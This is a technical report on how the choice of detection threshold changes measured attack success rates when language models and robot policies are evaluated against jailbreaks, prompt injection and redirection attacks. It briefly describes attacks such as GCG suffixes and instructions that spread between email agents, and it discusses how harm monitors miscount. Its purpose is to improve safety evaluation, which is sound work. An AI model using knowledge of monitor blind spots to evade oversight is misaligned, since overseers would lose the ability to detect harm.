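Experiments with harm detectors have addressed this question indirectly. Tehabsim and colleagues set per-model thresholds at α = 5% twice, first on curated instructions and then on prompts from real chatbot users. With the curated set, a detector called GradSafe caught more attacks on Llama-3 than on Llama-2 (86% against 78%, averaged over twelve attack families). With real users' prompts, it caught fewer on Llama-3 than on Llama-2 (65% against 70%). Both analyses recalibrated for each model, so describing a threshold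 as "per-model" is incomplete without specifying the benign data used to set it. GradSafe's developers had provided an official version only for Llama-2, so this pair of models is an imperfect test.

*What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) applied eight evaluators to the same 1,040 responses from Llama-2 and Llama-3. The models had been attacked with GCG, which appends an optimised string of characters to a request. The HarmBench classifier gave success rates of 4.4% for Llama-2 and 1.9% for Llama-3, while OpenAI's moderation tool gave 3.5% and 7.7%. The rates from human labels were 4.2% and 5.0%, which is no clear difference. Only the moderation tool's gap remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The rankings reverse because the detectors respond to different things, and moving a threshold wouldn't necessarily fix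 that.

An evaluator who keeps the verdict on every run can tell the two apart. Raising a threshold can only turn successes into failures, and lowering it can only do the opposite, so if verdicts on one model's runs change in both directions, something other than a single threshold has changed. *Phantom Success, Silent Failure* (2026), a study of simulated robot tasks, compared the original rules for judging task success with corrected ones. It found that some runs gained credit while others lost it, so the share of changed verdicts could exceed the change in the success rate.

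### How often rankings reverse

The best available evidence on how often rankings reverse comes from weather forecasting. *A Free Knob* (Munim, Saiem and colleagues, 2026) examined benchmarks that score how well a forecast predicts the areas where a storm exceeds a fixed radar intensity. A blurry forecast can put a storm in the right place and still score badly because its peaks are too faint to cross the threshold. The researchers recalibrated each of six forecasting systems separately on held-out data, using adjustments that rescale values without changing their order.

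Recalibration reversed the sign of the difference between models in 64 of 450 pairwise comparisons (14%), and in 46 of those the confidence intervals excluded zero both before and after. In one pair, which consisted of two independently trained versions of the same architecture, the second scored 29.5% below the first before recalibration and 5.3% above it afterwards. The 450 comparisons reuse the same six systems at different thresholds and settings, so they are far from independent, and the 14% is only a rough estimate.

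The further apart two systems were in their ratio of predicted to observed events, the more the comparison between them changed (a correlation of 0.90). In a separate test of two systems that both predicted about the right number of events, none of 29 comparisons reversed. In attack evaluations, the comparable measure is the share of benign runs that a shared threshold flags on each model. If the threshold flags 5% on one model and 26% on another, as with A and B, the ranking is suspect.

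Unlike Munim and colleagues, who could match each forecast to the storms that occurred, an evaluator who sets a threshold from benign runs has no comparable record of true harm, so the parallel is inexact in that respect.

### Other recalibration rules

Flagging a fixed share of benign runs is not the only way to recalibrate. An evaluator with human labels can choose the threshold that classifies the most labelled outputs correctly. At that threshold, lowering it slightly would gain exactly as many harmful outputs as it would wrongly add harmless ones. If harmless and harmful scores are normal with means m₀ and m₁ and a standard deviation of 1, and a share p of the labelled outputs is harmful, the threshold is

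t = (m₀ + m₁)/2 + ln((1 − p)/p)/(m₁ − m₀)

Suppose that harmless outputs score like a model's benign runs and harmful ones like its attacked runs. If the labelled examples contain equal numbers of each, the logarithm is zero and A's threshold is the midpoint, 1, which gives a success rate of 84%. If only 10% of the labelled examples are harmful, the threshold rises to 2.10 and the success rate falls to 46%, even though the model, attack and detector are the same.

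Another common rule is to count an output as harmful when the detector gives it a probability above 0.5. How accurate this rule is depends on the share of harmful outputs, because a detector's probabilities reflect some mix of harmful and harmless examples. If they are well calibrated for a set that is half harmful, 0.5 is the most accurate threshold for that set. With those same probabilities, the most accurate threshold for a set with 10% harmful outputs would be 0.9. If the evaluator uses one detector with one set of probabilities for every model, the 0.5 rule applies the same threshold to all of them.

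The rules give these success rates for the three models:

| Rule | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared threshold of 1.645 | 64% | 80% | 64% |
| Per-model, 5% of benign runs flagged | 64% | 44% | 32% |
| Per-model, best accuracy, 50% of labelled outputs harmful | 84% | 77% | 86% |
| Per-model, best accuracy, 10% of labelled outputs harmful | 46% | 24% | 0% |
| Probability above 0.5, calibrated on A with 50% harmful | 84% | 93% | 84% |

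Each of the three models is the most vulnerable under at least one rule. C's rate can be 0% because its benign scores are so spread out that, with only 10% of outputs harmful, any threshold would produce more false alarms than correct detections. The most accurate policy is therefore to flag nothing, which classifies 90% of outputs correctly but counts no attacks as successful.

Using labelled sets with different shares of harmful outputs for different models is even worse. If the share is 10% for A and 50% for B, the rates are 46% for A and 77% for B, but A has the higher rate when both models use the same share, whether 10% or 50%.

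*Just Ask Jev* (Guo, Deng and colleagues, 2026) gives evidence that a threshold of 0.5 doesn't transfer well between benchmarks. The study tested Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities instead of text, as a detector on 44 benchmarks for jailbreaks, deception and other failures. Jev ranked outputs well, with a median area under the ROC curve of 0.886. Its probabilities were much less reliable, and their average often differed from the actual share of failures in a benchmark. Fitting the threshold on ten labelled examples helped where 0.5 flagged too few outputs, but slightly lowered performance on the benchmarks with the most trustworthy labels. Ten examples may be too few. The study used one target model for each type of failure, so it can't show whether the right threshold differs between target models.

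*On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2024) found that safety classifiers were overconfident, poorly calibrated under attack and not robust to responses from different language models. One remedy it tested for responses was temperature scaling, which divides the log-odds by a constant. This can make the probabilities better calibrated, but it can't move any of them across 0.5, so an evaluator who keeps the 0.5 threshold will report the same attack success rate as before.

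When a judge gives whole-number ratings, the success rate can depend heavily on the cut-off. Wan and colleagues found that one judge, which rated responses from 1 to 5, gave a success rate of 4.6% with a cut-off of 3 and 1.3% when only a 5 counted. For a judge with a 0–10 scale, the rate stayed between 5.6% and 6.2% as the cut-off changed, because nearly all its ratings were close to 0 or 10.

With ratings like these, a small difference in benign runs can move a model's threshold by a full point. If 96% of one model's benign runs get a 1 and the rest get a 2, the 95th percentile is 1, so every attacked run rated 2 or higher counts as a success. If another model gets a 1 on 94% of benign runs and a 2 on the rest, its 95th percentile is 2, and a rating of 2 no longer counts. The two models' success rates could therefore differ a great deal, even though the models behave almost identically without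 an attack.

### Matching the rule to the question

Choosing which model to deploy, or judging whether a model meets a safety standard, depends on absolute harm, so a shared threshold is the right choice, provided that a given score corresponds to the same amount of harm on every model. B's 80% is then the relevant number, even though much of it comes from B's ordinary behaviour. The threshold's level still needs a justification, because the 1.645 in the example came from A's benign runs, and that is no reason to apply it to B.

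Munim and colleagues make a similar distinction about storm predictions. They see nothing wrong with a score that rewards predicting the right intensity at a physical threshold, which is a real skill, but treating that score as evidence that a system puts storms in the right places is a mistake. It would likewise be a mistake to cite B's 80% as evidence that the attack affects B more strongly than A.

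A per-model threshold with a fixed α suits questions about the attack's own effect. It also suits a developer who wants to run the detector as a monitor and can tolerate a set number of false alarms. C's 32% is a poor result for that developer, because the monitor would miss 68% of attacked runs. The same figure would make C look like the safest of the three models if it were read as an attack success rate.

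Choosing the most accurate threshold makes sense if the aim is to reproduce human verdicts on a known mix of outputs and a miss is as bad as a false alarm. It suits attack evaluations poorly because it requires knowing the share of harmful outputs in advance, which is what the evaluator is trying to measure. A cut-off of 0.5 has the same problem, though less visibly, and is defensible only if someone has checked the detector's probabilities on each target model's outputs, with roughly the share of harmful outputs that the attack produces.

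Even without a threshold, the evaluator has to choose between measuring harm and measuring change from each model's benign behavior. *One Attack to Fool Them All* also defines an average score over all attacked examples, which doesn't depend on a threshold. This average is 2 for model A and 2.5 for model B, which gives the same order as the shared threshold. Subtracting each model's benign average gives 2 for A and 1.5 for B, which is the order under per-model thresholds.

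Combining results from papers that used different rules can also mislead readers. Chouldechova and colleagues liken this kind of mismatch to a medical trial that compares three-year survival on the standard treatment with two-year survival on a new one. A difference in α alone is enough to cause the problem. If one paper reports a 37% success rate for A at α = 1% and another reports 44% for B at α = 5%, B looks like the easier target, although A has the higher rate at both settings.

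## Can a difference in benign behaviour be told apart from a moved threshold?

The hit rate and false-positive rate alone can't distinguish a difference in benign behaviour from a moved threshold. The shared threshold of 1.645 flags 26% of model B's benign runs and 80% of its attacked ones. If another model scored exactly 1 point lower on every run and the threshold were also lowered by 1 point, to 0.645, the detector would flag the same runs. Both rates would stay the same, as would d′ (1.5) and c (about −0.1). The same results can therefore come from a model whose benign runs score high or from an evaluator who has become more willing to call a run harmful.

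Each rate depends only on how far the threshold lies from a mean, counted in standard deviations. Adding the same constant to every score and to the threshold doesn't change the rates. Neither does changing the units, or any other rescaling that keeps the scores in order, if it is also applied to the threshold. Statisticians call this an identification problem. Different states of the world would produce the same data, so collecting more of the same data can't distinguish them.

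An evaluator usually sets the threshold, and so can rule out a moved threshold as the explanation for B's 26%, but two other explanations remain. B's ordinary runs may really do more harm, or the detector may give B's harmless runs higher scores, perhaps because of B's writing style. A per-model threshold cancels either effect. This makes the comparison fairer if the detector was wrong, but hides the extra harm if it was real, and the recalibrated rates look the same in both cases.

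### A visual illusion that looks like a decision

Psychologists have made the corresponding mistake with people. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, a line with outward-pointing tails looks longer than the same line with inward-pointing tails. Witt, Taylor and colleagues (2015), in *Signal detection measures cannot distinguish perceptual biases from response biases*, simulated observers who had to call lines of 5 and 7 cm "short" or "long". Perceived length varied with a standard deviation of 1.2 cm, and the observers answered "long" whenever it exceeded 6 cm. In the paper's diagram the tails shift perceived length by 0.8 cm. The rates that follow from those numbers are:

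| Case | Average perceived length (short line, long line) | Cut-off for "long" | Long lines called long | Short lines called long | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bias | 5 cm, 7 cm | 6 cm | 80% | 20% | 1.67 | 0 |
| Lines look longer | 5.8 cm, 7.8 cm | 6 cm | 93% | 43% | 1.67 | −0.67 |
| Observer lowers the cut-off | 5 cm, 7 cm | 5.2 cm | 93% | 43% | 1.67 | −0.67 |

The last two rows describe different minds and identical data. Many researchers had taken a change in c without a change in d′ as proof that an effect lay in people's decisions and not in what they saw. The simulation shows that this doesn't follow, since a purely visual effect produced exactly that pattern. (The paper prints the formula for c without the factor of −½, so its own values have the opposite sign and are twice as large.)

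The rows match only because both lines gain the same length. If the tails stretched each line by 13% of its own length, the long line would gain more, d′ would rise to 1.88, and moving the cut-off could not produce the same result.

The choice of baseline can also decide the conclusion. When two beeps accompany a single flash of light, people often report two flashes. Earlier studies compared two-beep trials with silent trials, found a lower d′ with two beeps and concluded that the beeps change perception. Witt and colleagues compared two-beep trials with one-beep trials. The d′ values were close (about 0.73 and 0.83), but c, on the scale used in the table, was about −1.04 with two beeps and 0.62 with one. They still think the illusion is perceptual, but they base that view on other kinds of experiment.

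An important exception for attack evaluations arises when a manipulation moves only one of the two distributions, because the other then shows where the threshold lies. This happens when an evaluator tries two attacks on the same target model, since the benign runs are the same for both. If 5% of benign runs are flagged each time and the hit rate rises from 40% to 60%, the stronger attack explains the rise. The false-positive rate is therefore the figure to check. Witt and colleagues recommend c for this case, but c would fall from 0.95 to 0.70 even though the threshold had not moved, because the midpoint between the distributions moved.

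Two target models can differ in both distributions, so the exception doesn't cover comparisons between models.

### How economists separated skill from thresholds

Radiologists diagnose pneumonia at very different rates, even when their patients are similar. Chan, Gentzkow and Yu (2021), in *Selection with Variation in Diagnostic Skill*, point out that standard methods attribute such differences to preferences alone, meaning where each doctor sets the threshold. Their analysis, which covered more than 4 million potential cases according to the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, also let skill vary.

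Medical records show only some of a radiologist's errors. If a radiologist finds no pneumonia and the patient soon returns with it, the record shows a miss. But if the radiologist diagnoses pneumonia, nobody learns whether the diagnosis was right. So for each radiologist, we know the share of patients diagnosed with pneumonia (D) and the share whose pneumonia was missed (M), but not the false-positive rate.

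If X-rays are assigned to radiologists at random, every radiologist's patients include the same share S with pneumonia. When a radiologist diagnoses pneumonia in a share D of patients and misses it in a share M, correct diagnoses are S − M of all patients and false alarms are D − (S − M). Suppose S is 10%. One radiologist diagnoses 8% of patients and misses 4%, which means 6% correct diagnoses and 2% false alarms. Another diagnoses 12% and misses 5%, which means 5% correct diagnoses and 7% false alarms. The second radiologist raises more false alarms and catches fewer cases. A lower threshold can't cause that, because it never adds misses, so the second radiologist must be less skilled. This holds for any value of S, as long as it is the same for both.

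Chan and colleagues found this pattern in the real data, where radiologists who diagnosed more pneumonia also tended to miss more of it. The inference requires that patients be assigned close to randomly among doctors working at the same place and time, and that later diagnoses reveal misses equally well for every doctor. Estimating each doctor's skill and threshold also requires an estimate of S and an assumption about the shape of the distributions, which they assumed were normal.

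The method transfers well to comparing harm detectors, since an evaluator can give every detector the same outputs and therefore the same share of harmful ones. It is less suited to comparing target models because, even under the same attacks, each model writes its own outputs, and the share that is harmful is what the evaluation is meant to measure.

The method also doesn't remove the ambiguity about B's 26%. It separates skill (d′) from threshold (c), but it can't distinguish a radiologist to whom every lung looks cloudier from one with a lower threshold. This distinction matters for target models because a high score can come from the robot's conduct, while a low threshold comes from the evaluator.

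### What breaks the tie

Raw scores on a common scale help most in telling the two apart. If two robots push objects 3 mm and 9 mm on their ordinary runs, the robots behave differently, whatever the threshold. The scale must mean the same thing for both models, which is true of millimetres but may not be true of a judge's score of 0.7.

If a threshold is fixed externally before anyone has seen how the models behave, it cannot have moved with a model's scores. The scores must also be on a common scale, because applying a threshold of 0.5 to every language model does not correct for a judge that scores one of them too high.

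Human labels cover the remaining case. Suppose the detector flags 260 of 1,000 benign runs from B, and people examine 100 of the 260. If they find 90 harmful, B does behave harmfully in many benign runs, but if they find only 5, most of the flags are probably false positives. Raters also have their own thresholds for harm, so the same raters should judge both models without knowing which model produced each run.

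*JailWAM* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) combines a common scale with human labels. The attacks target robot policies whose outputs come in incompatible formats, such as joint positions for one and gripper movements for another. The system adds up the movements to recover the path of the robot's hand, then draws that path and the limits of the workspace from two directions. A small vision-language model grades the drawing as safe, a failed motion or a catastrophic risk. People also watch and label the simulated runs.

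On 300 runs divided equally among the three grades, the detector that used the drawings matched people's grades 90.7% of the time. A version that used the raw action numbers matched them 33.3% of the time, the same as guessing.

A detector's benign rate can also be misleading when compared with human labels. Without an attack, the detector flagged 3.1% of runs by the policy X-WAM and 2.2% of runs by LingBot-VA, while people flagged 0.5% and 1.6%. X-WAM therefore looks worse than LingBot-VA by the detector's count but better by the human count. This pair is more of an illustration than a firm result, because the rates are low enough that chance could have affected the order, and because people judged whole simulated runs while the detector judged drawings. Under attack, the gaps between policies were far larger, and the detector and the people ranked all six policies in the same order, from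 LingBot-VA (87% by the detector, 84% by people) down to X-WAM (25% and 23%).

### Limits that don't depend on the robot

*SafeVLA-Bench* is the most thorough attempt at a fixed standard for robots, and it requires every threshold to come from outside the evaluated policies. Fan and colleagues check eight kinds of violation, including excessive contact force, pushing a bystander object, tilting a held object and the robot hitting itself. The force limit of 200 newtons is based on a technical specification for robots that work beside people. The torque limit of 87 newton-metres is a cap on the robot's joints. Other limits rest on judgement. Moving an object by 5 mm separates pushing it from touching it, and a tilt of 15° is a cautious stand-in for spilling.

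Each task has its own list of rules. Putting a bottle in a wine rack requires tilting it, for example, so the tilt rule doesn't apply there. A run is unsafe if it breaks any rule on its task's list. The scoring happens after the run, from recordings, and doesn't change the robot's task or its success criterion.

Fifteen of the 18 policies tested on LIBERO's tabletop tasks succeeded more than 90% of the time, but between 18% and 28% of their runs were unsafe even without an attack. Success was a poor guide to safety. InternVLA-M1 and π₀.₅ succeeded almost equally often (96.4% and 96.6%), but 18.5% of InternVLA-M1's runs were unsafe, compared with 22.4% of π₀.₅'s. On RoboCasa-365, a set of simulated kitchen tasks, 38–56% of each policy's successful runs broke at least one rule.

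Suppose an evaluator ignored these limits and gave each policy a threshold that flags 5% of its own unattacked runs. Even if every flagged run were unsafe, most of the unsafe runs would escape:

| Policy | Unattacked runs that are unsafe | Flagged by its own threshold | Unsafe runs left uncounted |
|---|---|---|---|
| VLA-Adapter | 18.0% | 5% | at least 13.0 points |
| InternVLA-M1 | 18.5% | 5% | at least 13.5 points |
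| π₀.₅ | 22.4% | 5% | at least 17.4 points |
| GR00T-N1.7 | 28.0% | 5% | at least 23.0 points |

The subtraction holds for any harm score, because it uses only the two percentages. If the score ranks some safe runs above unsafe ones, more unsafe runs go uncounted. At α = 1%, the range for the fifteen policies would be at least 17 to 27 points. The threshold also gives every policy the same 5%, which erases the ten-point gap between VLA-Adapter and GR00T-N1.7. That gap is a difference in behaviour, since both policies had the same tasks, measurements and limits. Any attacked run that is no worse than the uncounted unsafe runs will also go uncounted.

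Some of the unsafe runs reflect the task more than the policy. On 15 of the 58 tasks that at least three policies could complete, even the safest policy broke a rule in at least 20% of its successes. On one kitchen task, moving an object from a drawer to a counter, every policy broke a rule in every success. This inflates the overall level of unsafe behaviour, but it has less effect on comparisons within a benchmark, where the policies face the same tasks.

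### How much the limits matter

An outside threshold can still be wrong. Fan and colleagues tested how much this matters by rescoring the same recordings with different limits and comparing the rankings of policies. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when unrelated. Across six moderate changes, from half the usual limit to 2.5 times it, τ averaged 0.84. The top policy stayed the same in 72 of 90 comparisons across five groups of tasks and three safety measures.

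Those averages make the benchmark look somewhat better than it is, because in 33 of the 90 comparisons the new limit changed no policy's result, which guaranteed perfect agreement. For instance, no robot came near the torque limit. Among the other 57 comparisons, the average τ was 0.75 and the top policy stayed the same in 39.

The force limit matters most. Halving it gave a τ of 0.55 for the share of safe runs, so more than a fifth of the pairs of policies swapped places, ignoring ties. Raising it to 500 newtons changed which policy was safest, or created a tie for safest, in all five groups of tasks. Multiplying limits by up to ten lowered the average τ to 0.53. The paper attributes that last drop to a change in what is being measured, which seems fair because an object shoved 50 mm has clearly been pushed.

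The severity score depends less on the exact position of the limit than the other two measures do. A contact of 201 newtons and one of 500 newtons both count as a single violation, so the benchmark adds this score, which rises from 0 at the limit to 1 at a second, worse level (400 newtons for force). Keeping some of the raw score makes the ranking a little steadier. Under the moderate changes, the average τ was 0.87 for the severity score and 0.81 for the share of safe runs.

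The measurements have errors too. The simulator computes contact once per time step, which can distort brief impacts. Requiring a violation to last at least two steps removed 64% of the force violations on LIBERO. Under that rule, 10–22% of runs by the fifteen policies were still unsafe, so a per-model threshold at 5% would leave at least 5 to 17 percentage points uncounted. In a small trial on a real robot arm, video labels marked 4 of 26 successful runs as unsafe. The trial covered only two of the eight kinds of violation and is too small to check the simulator's rates, but it shows that unsafe successes also happen outside the simulator.

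### When a fixed threshold misleads

The case against per-model thresholds is strong when the score is in physical units such as newtons or millimetres, but weaker when the units depend on the policy.

In *RoboShackles*, Yin, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether robot policies hold still in dangerous situations. They edited images from real robot recordings to add hazards, such as a knife near a person's hand or a full sink under a tap, and gave thirteen policies 1,200 such cases with instructions in four languages. Each policy returned a planned movement as a list of numbers. They counted a response as safe only if the first six numbers of every planned step stayed below 0.01 in absolute value, and as an unsafe action otherwise.

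Ten of the thirteen policies scored 100% unsafe, and the others scored 99.92% (Moto), 98.92% (WoG) and 95.67% (OpenVLA). These scores can't be used to compare the policies, because the threshold of 0.01 doesn't mean the same thing for each. It is a centimetre for a policy that plans in metres, and a little over half a degree for one that plans in radians. If a policy outputs target positions instead of changes in position, even an arm that stays still will produce large numbers and count as unsafe. The scores could still reflect a near-total failure of safety, since these policies may well have no notion of refusing.

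The policies also return different amounts of output. OpenVLA plans one step at a time, so six numbers have to stay small. FastWAM plans 32 steps, so 192 numbers do. Suppose a nearly motionless robot keeps each number below 0.01 with 99% probability, independently of the others. The robot would count as unsafe 6% of the time with six numbers and 85% of the time with 192. OpenVLA had the lowest unsafe rate, but the order of the other policies doesn't follow the length of their plans, so output length can't be the whole explanation.

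Yin and colleagues varied the threshold from 0.1 down to 0.0001. The ten policies that scored 100% at 0.01 must also score 100% at 0.001 and 0.0001, so only thresholds above 0.01 could separate them. Even then, the policies use different units, so one may score lower at 0.1 simply because its units are larger.

A more basic problem is that no harmless cases were scored under the same rule. A working robot moves when asked, so it would presumably exceed 0.01 on ordinary instructions too. If the false-positive rate on harmless instructions is also near 100%, the unsafe rate is very weak evidence of how the policy responds to danger.

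Comparing one policy with itself before and after training is much better founded. Training WoG to stay still in hazardous scenes cut its unsafe rate from 98.92% to 9.67%. The units and the length of the plan were the same before and after, so the drop reflects a real change in output. The policy's success rate on ordinary tasks with a simulated WidowX arm fell only from 46.9% to 43.8%, so it hadn't merely stopped moving. However, the safe training examples were real recordings and the unsafe ones were edited or generated, so the policy may partly have learned to stop when an image looks artificial.

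A per-model threshold could instead be used to detect whether the arm is moving. An evaluator could record what each policy outputs when its arm is known to be still, and count only larger outputs as movement. This would correct for differences in units without allowing dangerous movements just because they are normal for a policy. It is better to convert every plan into the distance that the robot's hand travels, as Liu and colleagues do before drawing their paths, because the same physical limit can then apply to every robot.

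### Counting success by the attacker's target

Redirection attacks seem to avoid the problem, because Puthumanaillam and colleagues judge success by where the bowl ends up and so have no threshold to move. They also compare raw action distances only within one policy, never across families of policies.

A model's ordinary ability still affects the result because it affects which cases are tested. Each case pairs an original task with a target chosen by the attacker. Before searching for an attack, the researchers ran the policy on the original instruction, then told it directly to perform the attacker's task. They tested the attack only if the policy succeeded at both. This filter makes sense because if a robot can't put a bowl on a plate when asked, a failed attempt to trick it into doing so isn't evidence that it resists tricks.

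The filter also means that each policy faces a different set of cases, and weaker policies lose more of them. OpenVLA and VLA-0, a policy that writes its actions as text, show how much this can matter:

| Policy | Succeeds at original task | Succeeds at attacker's task when told directly | Attack success on tested cases | Attack success on all cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 76.5% | 69.4% | 91.8% | at most 64% |
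| VLA-0 | 94.7% | 91.9% | 82.8% | at least 72% |

The last column is calculated from the others. The share of cases where a policy succeeds at both tasks is at most the smaller of its two success rates and at least their sum minus 100%. Multiplying these limits by the attack success rate in each of LIBERO's four groups of tasks, then averaging, gives a range of 64% to 72%. The calculation assumes one target per original task and counts every excluded case as a failure for the attacker.

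OpenVLA is easier to redirect on the tested cases, but across all cases the attacker gets the chosen outcome more often with VLA-0, because VLA-0 is competent enough to carry it out. The filtered rate, which covers only the tested cases, measures how easily a small change of wording can hijack a skill the robot has. Estimating how often an attacker would succeed with a deployed robot requires the rate over all cases. *EnvTrap*, the benchmark that pairs trapped scenes with safe ones, comes closer to this overall rate because it keeps every pair in its denominator.

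The filter has the largest effect on long tasks, where at most 48% of OpenVLA's cases could qualify, compared with at least 72% of VLA-0's. OpenVLA's 86% and VLA-0's 77% on these tasks may therefore come from cases of quite different difficulty. Including only cases that both policies can complete would compare them on the same cases, but it would leave out the hardest tasks. Reporting how many cases the filter removed for each policy has no such drawback, and it lets readers work out limits like those in the table.

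## Does a threshold set on benign data keep its false-positive rate?

So far, this report has assumed that a per-model threshold at α = 5% flags exactly 5% of a model's benign runs. In practice, an evaluator estimates the threshold from a few hundred runs, so the true false-positive rate will be somewhat higher or lower. The benign runs used to set the threshold may also involve different tasks from the attacked runs. If the true rate is 8% on one model and 3% on another, part of the gap between their attack success rates comes from calibration error.

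### How far the rate can stray by chance

Suppose an evaluator scores n benign runs and sets the threshold at the k-th largest score. With n = 200 and k = 10, this is the rule from *OGAM* at α = 5%.

To find the true false-positive rate, replace each score with the share of all possible benign runs that would score higher. If the runs are independent and no scores tie, these shares are spread evenly between 0 and 1, whatever the shape of the score distribution. The true false-positive rate F is the k-th smallest of n such numbers, and it follows a Beta distribution:

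F ~ Beta(k, n + 1 − k), with mean k/(n + 1)

One can check this by counting. F is at most p exactly when at least k of the n scores fall in the top share p of the score distribution, and the binomial formula gives the probability of that. Ramos, Graziadei and Cabezas (2026), in *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws*, give an equivalent formula that looks different because they count k from the lowest score and describe the share of runs below the threshold. They stress that anyone who calibrates once gets a single draw from the distribution of that share, while the usual guarantee concerns only its mean.

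For n = 200 and k = 10, the mean is 10/201, or just under 5%, but 95% of the distribution lies between 2.4% and 8.4%. Model A's attacked scores average 2 standard deviations above its benign ones, so its attack success rate is Φ(2 − z(1−F)). That gives 51% at the low end and 73% at the high end. The same calculation for other calibration sets gives:

| Benign runs | Target rate | k | Plausible true rate (95%) | Model A's attack success rate |
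|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 5% | 10 | 2.4–8.4% | 51–73% |
| 1,000 | 5% | 50 | 3.7–6.4% | 59–68% |
| 200 | 1% | 2 | 0.1–2.8% | 15–53% |
| 1,000 | 1% | 10 | 0.5–1.7% | 28–45% |

Errors in the false-positive rate matter most at strict thresholds. Near 5%, each percentage point of false positives changes A's attack success rate by about 3.6 points, but near 1% it changes it by about 14. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, suggest that about 1,000 calibration examples are enough for most purposes. In their example, the target error rate is 10%, and the actual rate with 1,000 examples is typically between 8% and 12%. For an attack evaluation at α = 1%, 1,000 benign runs still leave a 17-point range in A's attack success rate.

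An evaluator can also use the Beta distribution to calculate in advance how many benign runs to collect, as *Safe, Out-of-Distribution-Adaptive MPC with Conformalized Neural Network Ensembles* (2024) proposes for outlier detectors in robot control. Keeping the true false-positive rate within one percentage point of 5%, with 95% probability, requires about 1,800 benign runs.

Checking the threshold on fresh benign runs helps, but the check has its own sampling error. *Benchmarking non-conformity score functions in conformal prediction* (2026) notes that finite samples affect the result both when setting the rate and when measuring it. A threshold with a true false-positive rate of 5% could easily flag anywhere from 2% to 8% of 200 fresh benign runs.

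The usual error bars on an attack success rate omit uncertainty about the threshold because they reflect only the sampling of attacked runs. With 200 attacked runs, A's 64% would have a margin of about 7 points either way, and uncertainty about the threshold adds about 11. More attacked runs would shrink the 7-point margin but not the uncertainty about the threshold.

### Separate thresholds add their errors

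Two identical copies of model A could get different measured success rates if each had its threshold set on its own 200 benign runs. Even with unlimited attacked runs, the rates would differ by more than 5 points about half the time and by more than 15 points about one time in twenty. With a shared threshold, both copies would have the same rate.

Sampling error also affects the gap between models A and B more when each model has its own threshold than when they share one. With exact per-model thresholds at α = 5%, A's success rate is 20 points higher than B's. If each threshold is estimated from 200 benign runs, the measured gap could plausibly be anywhere from 4 to 36 points. With an exact shared threshold taken from A's benign distribution, B's rate is 16 points higher. If that threshold is estimated from 200 of A's benign runs, the gap ranges only from about 14 to 19 points, because an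 error in the threshold shifts both rates in the same direction.

*Conformal Prediction Sets Quantify Information Gain* (2026) faces the same problem when it compares two calibrated predictors. Each predictor's realised error rate has its own Beta distribution, so the paper needs a separate bound on the difference between the two rates. For two models calibrated on 200 runs each, the true false-positive rates will differ by up to about 4 percentage points in 95% of cases.

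A shared threshold is therefore more precise. But for measuring how far the attack moves each model from its own benign range, it is better to reduce this noise by collecting more benign runs than by sharing a threshold.

### Repeated runs count for less

The Beta formula assumes that the benign runs are independent, but robot evaluations often repeat a few tasks many times, and runs of the same task tend to get similar scores. Ramos and colleagues work out the extreme case, in which each of b independent units produces m identical scores. The threshold then behaves as if it came from b scores instead of b × m.

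Suppose the 200 benign runs are 20 repeats of each of ten tasks, and the repeats score almost the same. The tenth-largest score then comes from the highest-scoring task, and the true false-positive rate on new tasks follows a Beta(1, 10) distribution. The mean rate is 9%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.3% to 31%. Real repeats vary more than this, so the uncertainty for most robot benchmarks should be between that range and the 2.4–8.4% range for independent runs.

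### When the benign data change

More calibration data reduces sampling error but can't correct for a change in the benign runs. If model A's threshold is exactly right and new tasks then raise its benign scores by half a standard deviation, the threshold flags 12.6% of benign runs instead of 5%. At α = 1%, the rate rises to 3.4%, a larger proportional increase. Ramos and colleagues describe this as moving the whole Beta distribution. More calibration runs make the distribution narrower, but around the wrong value.

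Tehabsim and colleagues ran the largest test of such a change for language models. They used 200 curated prompts from the Dolly dataset to set thresholds at a 5% false-positive rate for five detectors on four models. They then applied those thresholds to prompts from two collections of real chatbot conversations, ToxicChat and WildChat. On each collection, the false-positive rate exceeded 5% for 19 of the 20 combinations of detector and model.

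Chance explains little of this. Tehabsim and colleagues estimate that, with such a small calibration set, chance could raise the false-positive rate to about 9% at most, but 16 of the 20 combinations exceeded that on ToxicChat. When they recalibrated one detector, MTK, on equally small samples from ToxicChat, its false-positive rate stayed lower than with the Dolly threshold. A few suspicious prompts did not cause the excess either, since removing WildChat prompts with obvious signs of a jailbreak changed little. For MTK and one other detector, a likely reason is that some of the harmless examples they were trained on also came from Dolly, so new Dolly prompts scored low and pulled the threshold down.

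When comparing models, the size of the excess matters less than how much it varies between them. With the same 5% target, MTK's false-positive rate on ToxicChat was 11.6% for Llama-3 and 27.2% for Mistral. The share of attacks flagged depended just as strongly on the calibration data. Setting the threshold on ToxicChat instead of Dolly cut MTK's average share on Llama-2 from 97% to 57%, and another detector's on Mistral from 75% to 35%. The share rose from 4% to 9% for the detector HiddenDetect on Mistral, the only combination whose false-positive rate had stayed under 5%, because its Dolly threshold had been too strict.

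*Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (Xiao, 2026) reports an even more uneven result with two recent OpenAI models, gpt-6-luna and gpt-6.1-sol. The detector, DonkeyRail, looks for malicious instructions that spread between email agents by measuring how closely a reply resembles the records the agent has read. Xiao set the threshold just above the fourth-highest score among 192 legitimate replies, so that at most three would raise an alert. None did for either model, which means the top four scores were tied. Of 192 new legitimate replies from each model, the detector flagged 15 for gpt-6-luna (7.8%) and 69 for gpt-6.1-sol (35.9%).

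An evaluator who counted these flags as successful attacks would conclude that Sol was far more vulnerable than Luna, though nobody had attacked either model in these runs. Sol was probably flagged more often because it followed instructions better. Half of the legitimate requests asked the model to quote text or reuse a template, and both tasks require copying. Sol completed 93 of these 96 requests and Luna completed only 30, and the detector flagged every completed reply at its default threshold.

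The new replies used different request templates and different source formats, so the experiment can't show which change raised the false-positive rate. The 192 calibration replies also came from only 24 templates. In the extreme case where all replies to a template score alike, calibration would produce a threshold with a true false-positive rate of 7.8% or more about 14% of the time. Too few templates could therefore explain Luna's 7.8% but not Sol's 35.9%, because even in that case a rate that high would arise only about once in 40,000 calibrations.

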